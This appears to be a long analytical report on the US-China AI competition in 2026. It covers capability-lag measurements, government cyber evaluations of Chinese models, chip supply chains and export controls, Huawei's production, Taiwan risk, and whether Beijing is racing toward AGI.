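The shortest government estimate comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and concerns cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the institute found that models such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. NDTV presents this as a finding about AI in general, which overstates its scope.

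CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit the British estimate. CAISI found that the model matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old, in hacking, although GLM-5.2 was about six months behind overall. The two institutes work together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

A Chinese model can be only a few months behind in hacking and still solve far fewer challenges when American models are improving quickly. GLM-5.2 solved 39 per cent of CAISI's hacking challenges, while GPT-5.5 solved 71 per cent. Opus 4.6, an American model from February, solved 46 per cent, and GPT-5.5 came out only eleven weeks later.

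### Why "2.7 per cent" says little

Stanford's 2026 AI Index puts the American lead at 2.7 per cent. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into Elo ratings. The best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one had 1,464, a difference of 39 points, or 2.7 per cent of the Chinese model's score.

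That division has no useful meaning, because a rating of zero on Arena does not mean zero ability. Only differences between ratings matter. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would leave Arena's predictions unchanged but reduce the percentage gap to 1.6 per cent, while subtracting 1,000 would raise it to 8.4 per cent.

The useful calculation starts from the difference. On this scale, the chance that people prefer the leader's answer is

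1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

The American model would win about 56 of every 100 comparisons with the Chinese model. That is a real but small lead in what people prefer, and it is weak evidence about the models' ability at harder work such as mathematics or hacking.

The gap is still often given as a percentage. In October 2026, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* put it at "around 3 percent" and called it the lowest on record. If that figure is also a ratio of ratings, it has the same flaw.

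### Eight points and four months

The way researchers match models can also change the answer by months. Epoch AI compared open-weight models with frontier closed models from January to May 2026 and found that the open-weight models were behind by an average of four months and 8 points. The best open-weight models in those months were Chinese, so the result is also an estimate for China.

Those two numbers do not seem to fit together. Epoch's trend line for the frontier rises 14 points a year, so 8 points take about seven months. Epoch also says the gap is similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

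Most of the difference comes from what Epoch counts as catching up. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculates them many times, each time from a random sample of the test results. An open-weight model counts as level with an older closed model if it comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in this analysis, while Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months older, scored 153.5. Kimi had not caught up on the published scores, but it could still count as level under the 5 per cent rule.

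If an open-weight model must have the higher score outright, the average lag rises from four months to six. The remaining month or so is probably because the frontier jumps when companies release models, whereas the figure of 14 points a year is an average over nearly two years.

Both rules are valid. The lenient one uses the most recent frontier model that the follower could plausibly have matched, and the strict one uses the last model it appears to have beaten. But a reader who sees "four months" will usually assume the strict meaning, which gives a gap of six months.

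### Kimi K3

Kimi K3 came out on 16 July 2026 and did very well on some measures. On Arena, people preferred it to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website or app that users see. According to Axios, it was also ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's general text ranking and cost 40 per cent less.

Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Kimi K3 came third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5 was five weeks old at the time, so this ranking would imply a lag of about five weeks. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, thought the result overturned the "conventional wisdom" that China was six to eight months behind, and titled his report *China has caught up in frontier AI*. NDTV reports that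 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, used Kimi K3 to argue that the United States should not let excessive regulation slow it down.

Epoch's index gave a less dramatic result, as the 4.4-month lag shows. By 1 September Kimi K3 was ninth in Epoch's table, behind eight American models, seven of which were already out when it appeared less than two months earlier. Artificial Analysis had ranked it third, mostly because it scored some of those older models differently. Epoch put models such as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 slightly above Kimi K3, while Artificial Analysis put them below it. All eight models came from OpenAI or Anthropic, so Moonshot was also third by company on Epoch's table, just ahead of Google.

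Hacking was Kimi K3's weak point. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested it jointly and published the results a week after its release. One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known weaknesses in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser and scores how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent. The leading American models averaged 76 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The most serious outcome is running the model's own code on the target, which the American models achieved for an average of 20 of the 41 weaknesses and Kimi K3 for none.

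A second test simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven. The simulated network had no defenders and no alarms, so real attacks would be harder.

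UK AISI and CAISI called this assessment preliminary, and it covered only hacking. They estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, so that estimate is less certain than those for other models. They also tested the American models with some safeguards switched off, to measure the most they could do. The results do not contradict Kimi K3's success on Arena, because Chinese developers had caught up in building attractive web pages, which is a different skill from breaking into a browser.

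### The standings in late November

By the end of November the American lead looked large again. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis standings on 27 November with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Ahmed links China's position to limits on chips and an American crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

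The 18-point gap is not directly comparable with July's, because Artificial Analysis had changed how it calculates the index. Some of the apparent widening could come from harder tests that separate the best models more clearly. If so, the newer figure would better measure the gap in November, but it would not be evidence that China had lost ground since the summer.

Ahmed's headline says that Chinese models may fall behind by up to nine months, but the article cites an Epoch estimate of six to seven. The Epoch estimate is the better guide to the lag at that time because it is close to the long-run average and to the 5.9 months calculated from Epoch's September scores.

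47 is 28 per cent below 65. Seven weeks earlier, China Daily had put the gap at about 3 per cent. Neither percentage measures how long China would need to catch up.

A reasonable estimate of China's general lag in late 2026 is therefore six to seven months. The lag could be a few weeks for work that people judge by preference. It is probably longer than public tests suggest for difficult tasks that developers could not prepare for. Nobody outside the companies knows how much counting unreleased models would add to the lag.

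### How a steady lag can hide a growing gap

China could have stayed exactly seven months behind the United States while the gap in capability more than doubled, because the frontier has been advancing faster. Epoch AI finds that the frontier rose about 6 points a year before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and about 14 points a year after OpenAI introduced them in September 2024. A seven-month lag is worth 3.5 points at the old speed and just over 8 at the new one.

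Between early May 2024 and 15 July 2026, China halved its lag behind the United States, but the gap in capability tripled. At the start of that period, the best Chinese model was about 14 months behind the leading American one but only 3 points below it, because American models had barely improved since GPT-4. By the end, the lag was seven months and the gap was 9 points. The next day, Kimi K3 cut the gap to 5 points.

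Between those dates, China's lag behind the United States therefore shrank when measured in months but grew when measured in points. This may also explain part of the disagreement between CAISI and its critics, since CAISI's chart shows a widening gap in capability scores, while its text describes a lead that tends to be about eight months.

Points are still an imperfect measure of how much a lead matters in practice. Nobody knows whether a rise from 150 to 160 matters as much as a rise from 130 to 140. A small difference in score can also separate a model that can do something, such as take control of another computer, from one that can't.

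The lag is roughly how long it would take Chinese developers to reach today's American level if American developers stopped making progress and Chinese progress did not slow down as well. The gap is what the leader can do now that its rival cannot. OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers report that their models are accelerating their own research, and they expect AI progress to speed up further. If it does, a six-month lead would give a larger advantage while it lasted, but it would not last any longer.

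## Who controls the chips and data centres?

An advanced AI chip such as Nvidia's Blackwell depends on companies in at least four countries, but the US government can interrupt almost every step of its production.

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the Blackwell AI chip. Each Blackwell combines two large pieces of silicon, called logic dies, with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (Epoch AI, 2026). The dies do the calculations, and the memory supplies them with data. Nvidia owns no chip factories, so Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the dies. TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, to print the circuits. Most HBM comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea. TSMC mounts the memory beside the dies, and other companies build the finished chips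 into servers for data centres.

Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, but they also depend on Taiwan. Stanford HAI finds that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip.

| Step | Main companies | Governments that can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia (United States) | United States |
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | Netherlands, United States |
| Fabrication and packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | Taiwan, United States |
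| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea) | South Korea, United States |
| Data centre | Mostly American cloud companies | Host country, United States |

The United States appears in every row because it applies its export law to many foreign goods that depend on American technology. In November 2024, it ordered TSMC to stop shipping certain advanced chips after one was found in a Huawei processor, according to Zawya's *US blacklists Chinese companies over TSMC chips in Huawei processor*. That year, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, also restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

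American allies have also set their own limits on chip-making equipment. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes the American limits of 2023 as an apparent attempt to match recent Dutch and Japanese ones. The Netherlands, Taiwan or South Korea could in principle cut off American companies too, but this is unlikely because all three rely on the United States for defence.

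### How much compute each country has

The United States has most of the world's AI compute by every available measure. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated from customs records that 72 per cent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China (summarised in *Geopolitics of AI*). The Chinese figure includes chips made in China.

The American share of new compute is growing. It was 60 to 63 per cent in each year from 2022 to 2024 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week* (2026), an investment newsletter that reproduces Epoch's data. China received 18 per cent of the chips by number but a smaller share of the compute, because its chips are on average little more than half as powerful as the world average.

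Other measures give similar results but leave out different things. In May 2025 Epoch AI counted known clusters of AI chips and found that about three-quarters of their performance was in the United States and 15 per cent in China. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), who also used Epoch's data, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems and China discloses little. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

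*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a chip's location doesn't show who uses it, because customers can rent many AI supercomputers remotely. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that rented machines abroad could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. If the 10 per cent figure covers only chips inside China, this rented compute would raise Chinese developers' share to about 13 per cent.

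Smuggling makes the Chinese total more uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s (the usual unit for comparing chips) by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute. Its range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch made one estimate from reports of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and another from evidence of resale inside China, and the two largely overlapped.

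Most countries have almost no AI compute. Mreža's *Globalna AI računalna središta*, a Croatian magazine article from July 2025, reports that University of Oxford researchers found AI data centres in only 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suitable for training advanced models. The count covers cloud data centres, so it may miss machines that governments and companies keep for their own use. Over 95 per cent of AI chips came from American companies, so nearly all of these countries depend on a supply that the US government can license or refuse.

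### Export controls from 2022 to early 2026

In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. One rule limited how fast chips could exchange data with each other, so designers could comply by slowing the connections without reducing computing power. The bureau tightened the rules a year later by limiting computing power per unit of chip area.

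The Biden administration's last big rule, known as the AI diffusion rule and published in January 2025, reached well beyond China. According to the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it aimed to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to countries and companies that accepted security conditions. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

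Critics say this decision opened a gap. Financial Express' *US closes loophole that may have let advanced Nvidia, AMD AI chips* reports that for about a year, Chinese companies may have bought Nvidia's best chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. One industry source thought they could have bought hundreds of thousands. In May 2026 the bureau issued guidance that these sales needed a licence. The law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026) traces that requirement to November 2023 and says it never lapsed. Nvidia said the government had already told it the same. The problem may therefore have been weak enforcement more than a gap in the law.

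The US government also approved direct sales to China of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip. According to the Institute for Progress, Chinese regulators then banned companies from buying it, ostensibly to promote domestic chips. On 8 December 2025, the administration announced that it would permit sales of the much stronger H200.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the H200 decision into effect on 15 January. Officials previously refused such sales by default, but now judge each application separately. A seller must certify that exports will not delay American orders, and total shipments of a product to China cannot exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. The government collects a 25 per cent fee on each chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*.

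### The crackdown on rented chips

On 16 November 2026 the bureau addressed Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad with a new rule. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of compute. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s, while VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts it at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The two figures are compatible because a newer chip does more than twice the work of an H100. Both are far below the tens of thousands of chips that a frontier training run needs.

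The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for some American companies. It took effect on 19 November. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that data centres already serving Chinese customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get permission. CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia has told server makers to stop shipping to the four Asian countries.

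Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, has missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, according to two people who spoke to Reuters for a story The Business Times ran as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. One of them, speaking anonymously, blamed the delay partly on American companies' better defences against distillation, and said the new chip rule could delay the launch further, to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

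Moonshot has more to lose because it rents the compute it trains on and prefers foreign suppliers. The White House has said Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia servers in Thailand, according to Ryan Fedasiuk in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the company expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all foreign compute. In that case, Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027. Moonshot has been looking for machines to rent in Europe, but the rule applies there too.

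### Huawei's chips

China's main alternative to Nvidia is Huawei, which designs the Ascend AI chips. The table shows Epoch's central estimates of what the two companies will produce in 2026, with the average per chip calculated from the other two rows.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Total compute, in H100 equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Average compute per chip, in H100 equivalents | 0.6 | 3.9 |

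Nvidia will make about four times as many chips as Huawei, each six to seven times as powerful, for a total of about 26 times as much compute. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges that most favour Huawei, it would produce only 6 per cent as much compute as Nvidia.

Memory is the tightest limit on Huawei's chip production. Half of its chips in 2026 use a slower kind of memory that Chinese factories can supply in quantity, and about a third need stockpiled or smuggled high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as China made that year, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

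Fabrication is the other limit. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has no extreme ultraviolet machines, so it fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while TSMC fits about 224 million. Epoch expects TSMC to keep roughly this advantage until 2030. Huawei compensates by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix system has 384, compared with 72 in one of Nvidia's racks, but a larger system uses up more of the scarce chips.

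Futurum's *Escape Velocity* is more optimistic about China. It puts Huawei's AI chip revenue at $340 million in the third quarter of 2023 and $4.73 billion in the last quarter of 2025, and expects Chinese companies to reach the next generation of HBM by 2028. But Huawei's revenue is a poor measure of self-sufficiency, because a teardown of its leading chip of 2025 found logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

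Huawei's chips are better suited to running models than to training them. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, Huawei's newest Ascend chip moves as much data per dollar as Nvidia's B300, which often matters more than calculation speed when a model is answering users. Epoch AI reports that training is harder, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. DeepSeek's attempt to use Huawei chips delayed training of its next model, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs.

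### Efficiency and electricity

Chinese developers can also try to do more with the chips they have. Zhipu says that its 750-billion-parameter model, GLM-5.4, matches models with two to three trillion parameters. That is the company's own claim, but large savings are possible. Stanford HAI cites OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which did about as well as Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to careful work on its training data.

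Such savings help a follower reach a given level, but they don't necessarily help it catch up. Suppose the leader has ten units of compute and the follower has one, and someone publishes a method that makes training twice as efficient. The follower can now do what used to take two units, and the leader can do what used to take twenty. Only a method that the leader doesn't know or doesn't use will close the gap.

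The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much training compute as China, which would give it a 13-month lead if Chinese developers did not use distillation. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that distillation closes roughly half of that gap. The remaining lead is close to the measured lag, but this isn't independent confirmation because the institute used Epoch's Capabilities Index.

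China is adding electricity for data centres quickly, and Heffernan counts this among the areas where it is catching up fastest. Plentiful power lets a company run more chips, and less efficient ones, but it doesn't increase the supply of chips. Huawei's output for 2026 would still equal 880,000 H100s even if its customers had unlimited free electricity. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Electricity would matter more if American companies ran short of it and had to leave chips idle.

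### Do the controls preserve the American lead?

Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei can't catch Nvidia and that the controls should stay. Supporters of the controls can also point to how Chinese companies behave. If Chinese chips were good enough, Moonshot would have little reason to rent Nvidia chips in Thailand or to fear losing them. According to CNA, China's leading developers still rely heavily on Nvidia, especially for the early stages of training, which need the most compute.

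It's harder to show how much the controls have achieved so far. Chinese developers have stayed about seven months behind through four years of restrictions, but smugglers and foreign data centres supplied much of their compute, so the effect of strict controls is still unknown. The Moonshot source's forecast suggests it could be large. If the rule on rented chips holds, the release dates of Kimi K4 and GLM-5.5 will give early evidence of how much strict controls slow Chinese developers.

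Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is the best-known opponent of restricting chip sales to China. He argues that the sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. He has an obvious commercial interest, but some evidence supports his argument. Moonshot now plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training, and Zhipu and DeepSeek are already building systems with Huawei.

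However, Beijing's ban on the H20 counts against Huang's argument. China turned down American chips it was allowed to buy, and its 2017 plan listed high-end chips as a weakness five years before the controls. The controls probably give Chinese companies more reason to work with Huawei, but ending them would not make Beijing give up on its own chip industry.

Critics also say that the controls provoke retaliation, and the evidence for this is stronger. China cut off supplies of rare earth minerals and magnets, which American manufacturers need. According to SemiAnalysis, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States had to resume Nvidia sales to restart those shipments. VOA reports that after the November 2026 rule, China's Foreign Ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and promised "necessary measures".

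This looks like part of a security dilemma. Washington says it wants to keep chips out of China's military, but Beijing sees an attempt to hold back its whole economy. So far, though, retaliation in these cases has been economic, and in the rare earth dispute it led to a deal.

Much of the disagreement is about timing. If Epoch is right about Huawei, the controls will deprive China of far more compute before 2030 than its own factories can replace. After that, a larger Chinese chip industry could leave the United States with less influence than it has now. People who expect AGI within a few years therefore have a stronger reason to support the controls than people who expect it in the 2040s, even if they agree about what Huawei can make.

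### Taiwan and the risk of war

Chips affect what each side would lose in a war over Taiwan, but they did not cause the dispute. China's government has claimed the island since 1949, almost four decades before TSMC was founded.

An invasion or blockade of Taiwan would probably stop most of TSMC's production. That gives Beijing a reason for restraint, because China's economy depends heavily on imported chips. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply disruptions as the United States.

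If chip production in Taiwan stopped, the United States would lose more of its supply of advanced AI chips than China would. It receives most of TSMC's best AI chips, while export controls already keep many of them from China. American companies would keep the chips they had but could buy few new ones, and Huawei's small output would become a large share of the world's remaining production. The controls therefore weaken one of Beijing's reasons to leave TSMC alone.

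How much this matters depends on what Chinese leaders believe about AI. If they see it as an ordinary industry, slowing American companies would be a poor reason to start a war. But if they thought the United States was close to a decisive advantage, they might see stopping TSMC as the quickest way to prevent it. Outsiders can't know how much weight they give to chips.

The United States has a strong reason to defend Taiwan as long as it depends on TSMC. Moving advanced chip production to America would reduce US losses in a war over Taiwan, but would also give the US less reason to prevent one.

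## Is China's government racing to build general AI?

China's leading AI companies are only six or seven months behind the American frontier, but that doesn't mean they are trying to build AGI. Even if some of them are, their government may care more about other things. People who say that "China" is racing to AGI often fail to distinguish how advanced the companies are, what they are trying to build, and what the government's priorities are.

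Whether China's government is committed to building AGI would matter if the United States slowed down. A committed government could give its best laboratory most of the country's chips. Without that commitment, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba would keep competing for scarce chips.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, is a rough model of a state-run race. The American government set a single goal, gave it enormous resources and kept the work secret. In a race to AGI, China's government would probably make AGI a clear official priority, concentrate chips in a few projects and be willing to set safety rules aside.

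### What the Chinese plans contain

China's main plan for AI is *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), issued by the State Council, China's cabinet, and usually called AI Plus. Its targets are for the use of AI, with smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to reach a "penetration rate" above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030. The plan covers science, industry, consumption, welfare, government and international cooperation, with passages on farm machinery and care for the elderly.

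AI Plus does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. Some AI Plus measures, such as support for new model designs and very large computing clusters, would still help anyone building AGI.

The State Council addressed the plan to every province and ministry, so it is an instruction to officials as well as a public statement. This makes it better evidence of the government's priorities than a speech to foreigners, because misleading thousands of officials about those priorities would hinder the government's own work. The plan would not reveal a secret programme, though.

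The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the National People's Congress adopted in March 2026, mentions general AI in only half a sentence. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, an online post, gives the Chinese as 探索通用人工智能发展路径, or "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The phrase includes no target, date or budget. 通用人工智能 is the usual Chinese translation of AGI, but 通用 also means "general-purpose", so officials may be thinking more of a widely useful technology than of a machine that matches people.

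Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The Politburo, a small group of senior Communist Party leaders, called for attention to general AI in April 2023, but only in a short meeting summary.

Chinese planners use stronger language for goals they consider urgent. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution who testified to a US House committee, notes that the same Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American export controls, especially on chips. The plan contains no comparable instruction about AGI.

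### Evidence that the government isn't racing

Chan told the committee that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" but to use AI to improve many industries. In his view, the government and most of the AI industry are competing instead to make models cheaper to run, get people to use them, and put them into cars, robots and other machines.

Matt Sheehan, who traced the careers of Chinese AI researchers, similarly told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals within about five years.

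Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, is the best-known critic of the idea that China is racing to build general AI. He and the researcher Kristy Loke report in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, an article for The Wire China, that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent and see today's methods as a promising step but probably not enough. He concludes in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which Rendall and colleagues quote, that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

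China could disguise its goals more easily than its use of chips. Transformer finds no concerted government effort to centralise compute, which a serious state programme for AGI would need. The Five-Year Plan does include a national computing network, but Kendra Schaefer, a consultant writing in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), explains that its purpose is to send work to data centres with spare capacity. Training a frontier model requires tens of thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, preferably in one place, whereas this network spreads jobs across scattered machines.

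China's ban on buying Nvidia's H20 chip also fits poorly with a race to AGI. A government in such a race would have had a strong reason to get every available chip, even while building up its own chip industry.

Spending is weaker evidence. According to Chan, Alibaba plans to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Transformer similarly compares the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft has put into OpenAI. But Chinese companies have less capital and cannot freely buy the best chips, so they may want AGI as much as American companies do, even though they spend less.

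### Evidence that it is, or soon could be

Some of China's most important AI companies do want to build AGI. Transformer reports that the heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu have all said so. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a starting point and superintelligence as the eventual goal.

The government is giving such companies more freedom. Ben Murphy, who manages translations at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), writes in the DigiChina forum that the Five-Year Plan gives leading companies more say over which technical methods to pursue in state-funded projects. If their executives choose AGI, the government could end up funding a race to build it without having ordered one.

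Official support is also large. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports that the state-owned Bank of China announced a 1 trillion yuan investment. Chan describes a new $138 billion national venture fund whose main targets include AI for robots. In the DigiChina forum, Paul Triolo, the consultant quoted earlier on Chinese chips, notes that the plan also explores building very large computing clusters. These would be much more useful for frontier training than a network of scattered data centres.

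China's interest in robots could be part of an AGI programme. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that larger language models will lead to AGI. According to Transformer, he and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, believe that AGI must be able to act in the physical world. The sentence about general AI in the Five-Year Plan also mentions "embodied" intelligence, meaning AI with a physical body. Most of the robotics money is probably for factories and consumer products, but if Zhu is right, it could also fund research that leads to AGI. American observers who looked only for a Chinese version of OpenAI might miss this research.

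Chinese officials also use the language of strategic rivalry. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a think tank, counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one. He points to military metaphors such as "storm heavily fortified positions" and references to "fierce international competition". The plan's military goals include getting the armed forces to use more AI, according to Janes, a defence publisher. This shows that Beijing sees AI as a strategic contest, but not that its goal is to build AGI.

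A secret programme would not appear in public documents. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Reuters report that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States because of security concerns. A government protecting an AGI project might do this, but so might one worried about trade secrets or arrests. A project large enough to overtake OpenAI would be hard to hide. China has only about a tenth of the world's AI compute, so its companies would notice if the state took a large share.

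A future change of policy is more plausible than a large secret programme. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues in the DigiChina forum that once China decides a sector is strategic, it can align laws, permits and local experiments faster than democracies usually do. China had supported its chip industry for decades, for example, but Chan says American restrictions led the government to make self-sufficiency a priority across the whole supply chain. He calls the result a "Manhattan Project-like" programme.

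Beijing could make a similar decision about AGI. It adopted the Five-Year Plan in March 2026, four months before the release of Kimi K3, and leaders who doubted AGI then may have changed their minds. The Foreign Ministry publicly complained about trade and security in response to the American chip rule in November, which gives little sign either way.

In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the best-known proposal that assumes a race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) quotes its call for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. A supporter could argue that the United States shouldn't wait for proof of a Chinese project, because by then it might be too late to catch up. Even an argument based on the risk of waiting would need evidence that China was at least likely to start such a project, and the proposal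 shows only what American advisers feared.

The original Manhattan Project is also a warning about such fears. The United States began it partly because it feared a German atomic bomb. By the end of 1944, American investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near building one, but the project continued.

China's government was probably not organising a race to AGI in early 2026. It was trying hard to make its own chips and to spread the use of AI, and it supported companies that want AGI for their own reasons. Its decisions about chips are the best evidence for this view. If it decided to give one laboratory a very large cluster, or to buy every foreign chip available, that would be a good reason to change the view.

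### The same test for Washington

The US government has talked about a race more openly than China's, but its conduct doesn't fit a state-run race to AGI either.

| | Chinese government | US government |
|---|---|---|
| Main stated aim | Use of AI throughout the economy | "Global dominance" through wide use of American technology |
| Position on AGI | Will "explore" ways to develop it | Fear of losing to China under Biden; divided under Trump |
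| Control of compute | Coordinates data centres, but no single AGI project | Leaves nearly all of it to companies |
| Conduct that does not fit a race | Banned purchases of Nvidia's H20 | Approved sales of the H20 and H200 to China |

Under President Biden, the fear of losing AGI to China strongly influenced policy. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how a general concern about the misuse of advanced AI turned into a focus on China. The United States then tried to help its own companies reach AGI while slowing Chinese ones with export controls. In January 2025, Axios reported that officials had privately described almost every decision as a way to keep China from reaching AGI first.

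The Trump administration still described AI development as a race, but partly changed the goal. Its 2025 AI Action Plan says in its first line that "the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. But Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, the administration's best-known AI adviser, said that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's".

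This helps explain the chip sales. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) contrasts the plan's slogan, "Winning the Race", with the US government's decision to resume H20 sales. Selling chips to China can count as winning if the aim is market share, but it helps a rival if the first country to reach AGI gains a lasting advantage.

The lack of a state project matters less in America than in China, because American companies already have the chips and money to race without one. Their government can speed them up just by removing obstacles, and the Action Plan calls for fewer regulations and faster approval of AI infrastructure. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke conclude that the race to AGI is between American companies, which use the possibility of Chinese AGI to justify it.

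### How companies use the race

American technology companies cited competition with China to argue against regulation long before ChatGPT. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting facial recognition could leave the United States behind Chinese competitors. Transformer also recounts a New Yorker report that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

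The argument has since become more common. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz urged Californians to oppose SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, saying it would "let China take the lead on AI". The American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, made a similar case against state AI laws. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for the Action Plan, and used the rivalry to argue for policies including faster construction of data centres and looser copyright rules.

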